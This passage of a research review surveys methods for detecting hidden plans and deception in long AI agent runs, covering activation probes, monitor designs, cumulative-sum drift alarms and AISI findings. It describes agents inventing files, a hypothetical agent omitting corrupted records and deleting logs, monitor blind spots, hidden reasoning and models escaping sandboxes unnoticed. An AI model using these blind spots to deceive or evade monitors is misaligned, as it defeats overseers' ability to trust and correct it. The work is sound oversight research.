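A decision can also be readable before the model has written the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. In some cases the probe could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

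Other studies predict whether an answer will be correct. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) predicted, before the model wrote its first token, whether its chain of reasoning would succeed, and in some cases the later steps did not improve the prediction. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, obtained good predictions after a few tokens. On harder questions, predictions from later tokens became less accurate, partly because most answers still in progress by then are to hard questions.

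These results are weaker evidence of planning than they may seem, because a probe could predict failure from signs that a question is difficult, even if the model had not decided anything. Comparing the probe with features of the text helps, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass each activation through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe on the activations scored 0.777 at predicting whether the first final answer would be correct, while simple features of the text scored 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. The activations therefore contained information that those features missed, but that information may still have been the difficulty of the question.

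Esakkiraja and colleagues' result is more relevant to intent, because they predicted an action and then changed it. The result also fits all three accounts of where a plan is kept. A decision that is readable before the reasoning begins could be present at every later token, it could stay at the end of the prompt until the model acts, or the model could reach it again from the same prompt.

### Evidence from long agent runs

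Few studies follow a later decision through a long run. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B worked for up to 30 turns on tasks it could not complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Without being told to deceive, it ended some runs with an honest report of the problem and others with a guess or an invented file. For each run, the researchers identified the first step that revealed the outcome and averaged the activations from the steps before it. They then trained a detector on these averages from 1,500 runs to predict how a run would end.

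On 500 new runs, half of them deceptive, the detector scored 0.894. When the researchers left out the last seven steps before the outcome, it scored 0.904. This seems to be good evidence that a deceptive outcome is readable well in advance, though the two scores may not cover the same runs, because only runs with more than seven steps before the outcome can contribute to the second.

The results are less striking when steps are counted from the beginning. The detectors averaged 0.512, barely above chance, with activations from the first step alone, and 0.800 with the first ten steps. One explanation for the low first score is that the agent has no reason to deceive until it runs into the obstacle. Another is that the researchers trained the detectors on averages over the steps before the outcome and applied them unchanged to the first step, where the same information might take a different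 form. Most of the detectors fell back to about chance with eleven steps, which can't be explained by a plan building up gradually.

Li and colleagues stress that their labels describe what the agent did, not what it intended. The detector might be responding to repeated failed attempts during a run. A model that reads the log could perhaps recognise those too, but the study doesn't compare the detector with one.

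The researchers also changed outcomes by pushing the agent's activations towards the average for honest runs as it continued a run the detector had flagged. Of 216 flagged runs that would have ended in deception, 121 became honest. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest did not stay honest. The push acted only on the tokens the agent was writing, not the earlier context, so it could make an agent more honest whether or not the agent had stored a plan.

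In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran the same question-answering tasks repeatedly with Llama-3.1-70B. When the activations at step 4 were more alike across runs, the runs as a whole varied less. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity at step 4 accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability. This result bears on when an agent settles into a course of action, but it doesn't show whether that course is honest.

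*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a task closer to the database example. A monitor must predict whether an unethical action will follow from only the opening steps of a run, each harmless by itself. The methods compared include linear probes. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays complete runs through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and uses probes for falsification, concealment and evasive wording. It scores each run by its highest-scoring token. This suits a plan that is readable at only one moment, whose signal Li and colleagues' averages would dilute. But the activations come from the model that rereads the run, so they can't reveal a plan that the agent stored but never expressed.

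None of these studies tracks a single plan from its start, through steps where it plays no part, to the moment the agent acts on it. Li and colleagues' runs would be a reasonable place to try this. Researchers could score each step separately, remove the signal at the first step where it appears, and let the agent continue without further edits. If deceptive runs then became honest, the agent's behaviour would have depended on something it stored or carried over from that step.

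## Monitoring long runs step by step

Researchers can rerun an agent as often as they like, but a company running thousands of agents needs a monitor that flags problems during a run. The monitor is typically a second language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Reading the whole run before each verdict takes a lot of compute, so the designer must decide how much of it the monitor sees. The monitor takes the unseen steps as given, so they serve as its reference.

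### Four designs

Suppose the database agent's run has 43 steps of 2,000 tokens each, and the monitor gives a verdict after every step.

| What the monitor reads each time | What it takes as given | Tokens read over the run |
|---|---|---|
| The new action or code change | Everything before it | 86,000 |
| The new step and the five before it | Everything older | 486,000 |
| The new step and a 500-token summary | Whatever the summary omits | 107,000, plus 21,000 written |
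| The whole run so far | Nothing in the log | 1.9 million |

The number of tokens the monitor reads in the last design grows with the square of the run's length. A 500-step run would take 250 million tokens, compared with 1 million for reading each step alone. Software can avoid much of this work by storing results for text the monitor has already read. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, assume in their cost estimates that monitors can reuse 85% of their input. A company could also have the monitor read the whole run once, at the end, which would take only 86,000 tokens but would be too late to stop anything.

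A monitor that reads each step alone would find little in this run. At step 2 the agent reads the output of a test, and at step 43 it writes a plausible report. Unless the agent writes down its plan, neither step looks suspicious. If the agent also sends error messages to a separate log file at step 10 and at step 30 adds a script that deletes old logs, each code change looks ordinary, but together they destroy the evidence of the corrupted records. Letting the monitor read the five previous steps as well doesn't help, because at step 43 it would read back only to step 38.

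A monitor with the whole run can compare the test output with the report and notice that the report leaves out the corrupted records, without having to detect the plan. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison is valuable, since their model answered far more questions correctly from the full record than from the agents' reports. The comparison wouldn't show whether the agent planned the omission or forgot. A monitor with a summary can make the comparison only if the summary still mentions the corrupted records at step 43.

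### When more context helps

Showing the monitor more doesn't consistently improve its measured performance. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on coding runs in which an agent oversteps its task, for instance by sending secrets to an outside server. The monitors saw one step at a time and judged each action before the agent carried it out. A language model that judged each step in context caught 95% of the runs with violations and flagged 6% of the clean ones. A list of 847 suspicious text patterns caught 86% but flagged 78% of the clean runs. Its alarms came an average of five steps before the violation, in response to harmless code.

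In a separate comparison, the language model did somewhat better when it was also given the five preceding steps than with the current step alone. Giving it the whole history lost part of this gain, and each addition made it slower. It also did worse on longer runs. The runs averaged only 13 steps, so a monitor can apparently lose track of relevant information long before its context window is full.

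Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alarm that comes before the first violating action. This makes sense for their purpose, because most such alarms were responses to harmless code. But the same rule would count an alarm at step 2 of the database run as 41 steps too early. Tuning a monitor to this score would train it to ignore a plan until the agent acted on it.

How much a long context hurts detection also depends on the model that reads it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) placed requests for help with cyberattacks inside prompts of up to a million tokens, mostly program code. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models they used as monitors, missed 11% of attack requests in short prompts and 55% of those in long prompts. The two larger models missed slightly fewer in the long prompts than in the short ones, although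 the two sets contained different requests.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a similar split among seven monitors on runs of 2 to 64 turns. Here the monitors received a pair of runs and a rule for comparing them. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short runs did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-run results predicted the drop. The average over all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that no individual monitor followed. A company would therefore have to test its own monitor on runs as long as its agents' real ones.

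The same paper includes a case in which no amount of context could help. It constructed two kinds of runs whose transcripts had the same statistics, and showed the monitors one run at a time. At every length, the monitors were right 49.6% to 50.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Identical data must lead to identical verdicts, which is also why nobody could detect the attack on the halving sensor. The whole-run monitor would face the same limit if the database agent's log left out the test output and everything that followed from it.

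Seeing more of the agent's reasoning does seem to help monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that saw an agent's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Longer reasoning gives the agent more chances to mention a plan, while routine actions, such as forty steps of renaming fields, mostly add to what the monitor has to read.

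### Carrying a summary forward

Summaries are meant to give a monitor the benefit of reading the whole run while processing much less text. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) includes a monitor of this kind. It receives the user's request, a summary of the run so far and the next excerpt. It then writes a new summary and scores how suspicious the agent's cumulative behaviour is, so it can flag the run even if the latest excerpt looks harmless.

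Repeated rewriting can drop important details from the summary. Suppose the summary mentions the corrupted records after step 2, and each later rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping this detail. The detail then survives 40 rewrites only 45% of the time, or 13% of the time if the chance per rewrite is 95%. At step 10 there is no way to tell that the report will leave the records out, so dropping them from the summary may seem sensible. The monitor could instead keep a list of unresolved problems and remove an item only when the agent has fixed or reported it. This list would grow with the number of problems rather than the number of steps.

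Where a monitor divides the run also matters. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that simple division can separate an action from the observation that explains it. Its method for judging the quality of long runs looks for suitable places to cut the run into batches, carries a memory from one batch to the next, and combines the results at the end.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to judge whether an agent is drifting. Before each action, its monitor provisionally adds the action to a graph of everything the agent has done and to a list of problem-solving phases, then checks both against the rules. This record loses nothing to careless rewriting, but it covers only the kind and order of actions. It would probably show that the database agent ran a test and later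 wrote a report, but not that records were corrupted.

People who review a run afterwards face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens. Their tool uses language models to divide such a run into labelled phases and links each label to the turns it came from. AISI warns that these labels can be wrong or misleading, but reviewers can use the links to check them. If the report seems suspiciously positive, a reviewer can read the original output from the testing phase, which a monitor with only a summary can't do.

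### Slow drift

Suppose a monitor scores how far each step moves the agent away from its assigned task, and raises the alarm if any step scores 0.5 or more. If every step scores 0.02, the alarm never goes off, although the agent has moved by 2 after 100 steps. The monitor can catch this drift by also keeping a running total of the scores, which would reach 0.5 after 25 steps.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for this kind of problem, the cumulative sum:

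S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + d_t − k)

Here d_t is the score of step t, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation that keeps small harmless scores from adding up. The sum starts at zero and never drops below it, so a long harmless stretch can't make it negative and delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a limit h. With k = 0.01 and h = 1, each step in the example adds 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so the alarm goes off at step 100.

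If the monitor could measure the agent's total distance from its task directly, an alarm set at 0.5 would go off at step 25. The cumulative sum is a substitute for that measurement when only the increments are available.

The sum is also a poor record of a single event. Suppose the monitor scores step 2 of the database run as slightly odd, at 0.3, which is too low to trigger the per-step alarm. Subtracting the allowance of 0.01 leaves the sum at 0.29. If the routine steps that follow score 0, the sum falls by 0.01 each time and is back at zero by step 31, twelve steps before the report. A smaller allowance would make the sum fall more slowly, but would also let more harmless variation accumulate.

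### The price in false alarms

Real scores are noisy. Suppose each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and harmless steps score 0 on average. A run of unlucky errors can then push the sum to its limit even though nothing is wrong. A standard approximation for cumulative sums gives these averages:

| Limit h | Steps until a false alarm in a harmless run | Steps until an alarm when the drift is 0.02 |
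|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 67 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 160 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 260 |

With a limit of 1, noise moves the average alarm from step 100 to step 67, because chance errors help push the sum over the limit. Raising the limit makes false alarms much rarer, and each increase delays detection by only about 100 steps. That delay is worthwhile in a run of thousands of steps, but the database agent would have finished long before the alarm. If the noise were twice as large, a limit of 1 would produce a false alarm after about 47 steps on average and detect the drift after about 31, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of drift.

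Errors that always go in the same direction are worse. Suppose an agent's slightly unusual coding style leads the monitor to give every harmless step a score of 0.015. Even without noise, the sum rises by 0.005 per step and causes a false alarm at step 200. Raising the allowance to 0.02 would prevent this, but the monitor would then never detect the drift of 0.02.

Real violations are rare, which makes the problem worse for every design. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8% of runs contained a violation, 60% of their language model's alarms would be genuine. With the same error rates and one violation in a thousand runs, fewer than 2% of alarms would be genuine.

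### Probes on long transcripts

Probes take much less compute than a second language model because they use activations that the agent's model has already computed. A probe can score every token, but the scores then have to be combined. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways to do this in their cyberattack tests. The last column covers conversations that begin innocently and turn into an attack over several turns.

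| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 88% | 0% | 36% |
| The same, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0% | 82% | 21% |

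Simple averaging fails because an attack of 1,000 tokens contributes only about 0.1% of an average over 900,000. Taking the highest single score solves this, but then an error on any one token can cause a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, 59% of harmless prompts of this length would be flagged. Taking the highest average over a short window is a compromise, since text outside the window doesn't dilute the score and a single stray token can't easily raise it. Training the probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor Gemini for misuse.

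Each activation in a ten-token window contains what the model has gathered from earlier text, so the window reflects more than those ten tokens. If the database agent carried its plan from token to token, a window almost anywhere in the run could reveal it. If it instead stored the plan at step 2, the highest-scoring window could still fall there, because the probe checks every window.

Attacks that develop gradually remain hard to detect reliably. Two other probes missed only 3% and 5% of the multi-turn attacks, but they also flagged 70% and 75% of harmless conversations about similar topics.

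Alfano and colleagues use a probe with its own memory, a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size state at every token and bases each score on that state. It can therefore combine the current token with earlier ones, and the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the run. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from agent runs, to recognise requests for harmful hacking and the model's help with them.

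Each monitor was set to flag at most 5% of harmless runs in a validation set. On new runs, the recurrent probe caught 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for a language model that read the text. All the monitors became less accurate when more text came before the passage, but the recurrent probe remained the most accurate. Few runs were very long, and the passages differed in content as well as position, so length may not be the only cause of the decline. The recurrent probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to a million tokens.

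A probe like this could in principle retain information about a plan that the agent no longer represents at the current token, which would help at step 20 if the agent had stored its plan at step 2. However, Alfano and colleagues label each passage separately and train the probe to give harmless passages low scores even after a harmful one, so that an agent can continue with legitimate work after refusing a request. In the database run, the probe's score might rise at step 2 and fall by step 3, so someone would have to keep a record of it. When they gave each whole run a single label, the probe became better at detecting that a run contained harm but worse at locating it.

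Both studies concern users who misuse a model. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work on a model that tries to avoid detection.

### Averaging activations and choosing positions

Natural language autoencoders can describe things that nobody has trained a probe to find, but they are far more expensive than probes. Describing averages over a window saves money and helps with signals that last through a passage, but it dilutes a signal found at only one position, as happened with the secret words.

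Bazzani and Mossing partly overcame the dilution by training an autoencoder on both single activations and averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens, with averages making up a quarter of the examples. This autoencoder recovered more secret words from wide windows than one trained only on single activations, and did about as well on most other tests when given one activation at a time. An investigator could therefore scan a run with little compute by using wide windows, then return to single positions wherever a description looked suspicious. A plan readable at only one token might still be too faint to notice in the first scan.

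In another version, the describer also received a weighted combination of all the earlier activations. This helped it identify when a book was written, but made little difference elsewhere. The rebuilder still had to reproduce only the current activation, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the describer may leave out useful information that doesn't help with that task. At step 20, the describer could therefore receive the plan from step 2 but not mention it, because the current activation doesn't contain it.

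The alternative is to describe single activations at a few well-chosen positions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how to choose them, using 4.7 million descriptions from four datasets. Two datasets contained prompt injections or similar attacks, one contained lies, and one came from models with a secret word. For every position, a language model read only the description and judged whether it was about the threat. The researchers then compared methods for picking good positions without first generating descriptions.

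Thirteen of the candidates measured the model's computation. Some of these measured change directly, such as how far an activation had moved since the previous token or how much the latest token had altered the model's prediction. A simple classifier that used only a token's position and its role in the chat format did better than the best of these measurements in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. On three of the four datasets, describing only the 5% of positions chosen by this classifier kept 95.8% of the success rate of describing every position. Large changes between neighbouring tokens are so far a poor guide to where an investigator should look, at least for these threats.

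The classifier learned from labelled examples where to find the threat, which was in a fixed part of the conversation in each dataset. An investigator looking for a hidden plan would not have this advantage, because an agent could form a plan after any of forty tool results. Describing even 5% of positions in the 86,000-token database run would also produce about 560,000 tokens of text, more than six times the length of the run, because a description averages 130 tokens. Someone would then need another monitor to read the descriptions.

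### How oversight of long runs stands

For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. In its own summary in May, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI judged that existing methods largely worked well for current systems but relied on properties that might not last. In their executive summary, Taylor and colleagues rank written reasoning as the most informative thing to monitor. They treat monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. A report that leaves out a fault is not obviously incriminating. Simple probes were entering commercial use, but more advanced ways of reading activations were not yet mature enough for most safety-critical purposes.

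The report also warns about changes in how agents store memories. Current agents keep their notes between sessions as text, which a monitor can read. Future agents might store vectors instead, or keep updating their weights. A plan could then pass from one run to the next without appearing in either log. Even a monitor that read the whole second run would treat the plan as part of the starting point and leave it unexplained.

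Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December, the institute's pre-release tests of new models showed many of the useful properties weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news summary of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Deciding to leave a fault out of a report is presumably much easier, so the agent may be able to plan it without writing anything down.

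AISI also tested a monitor that saw only the actions of models trying to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the least protected sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all test runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that monitoring actions alone works better when the agent has to do more to escape.

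In another test relevant to long runs, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. That difficulty should help a monitor that reads the reasoning throughout, if the agent has to keep thinking about what it is hiding. The database agent may not have to, because its plan has no bearing on its work between steps 3 and 42.
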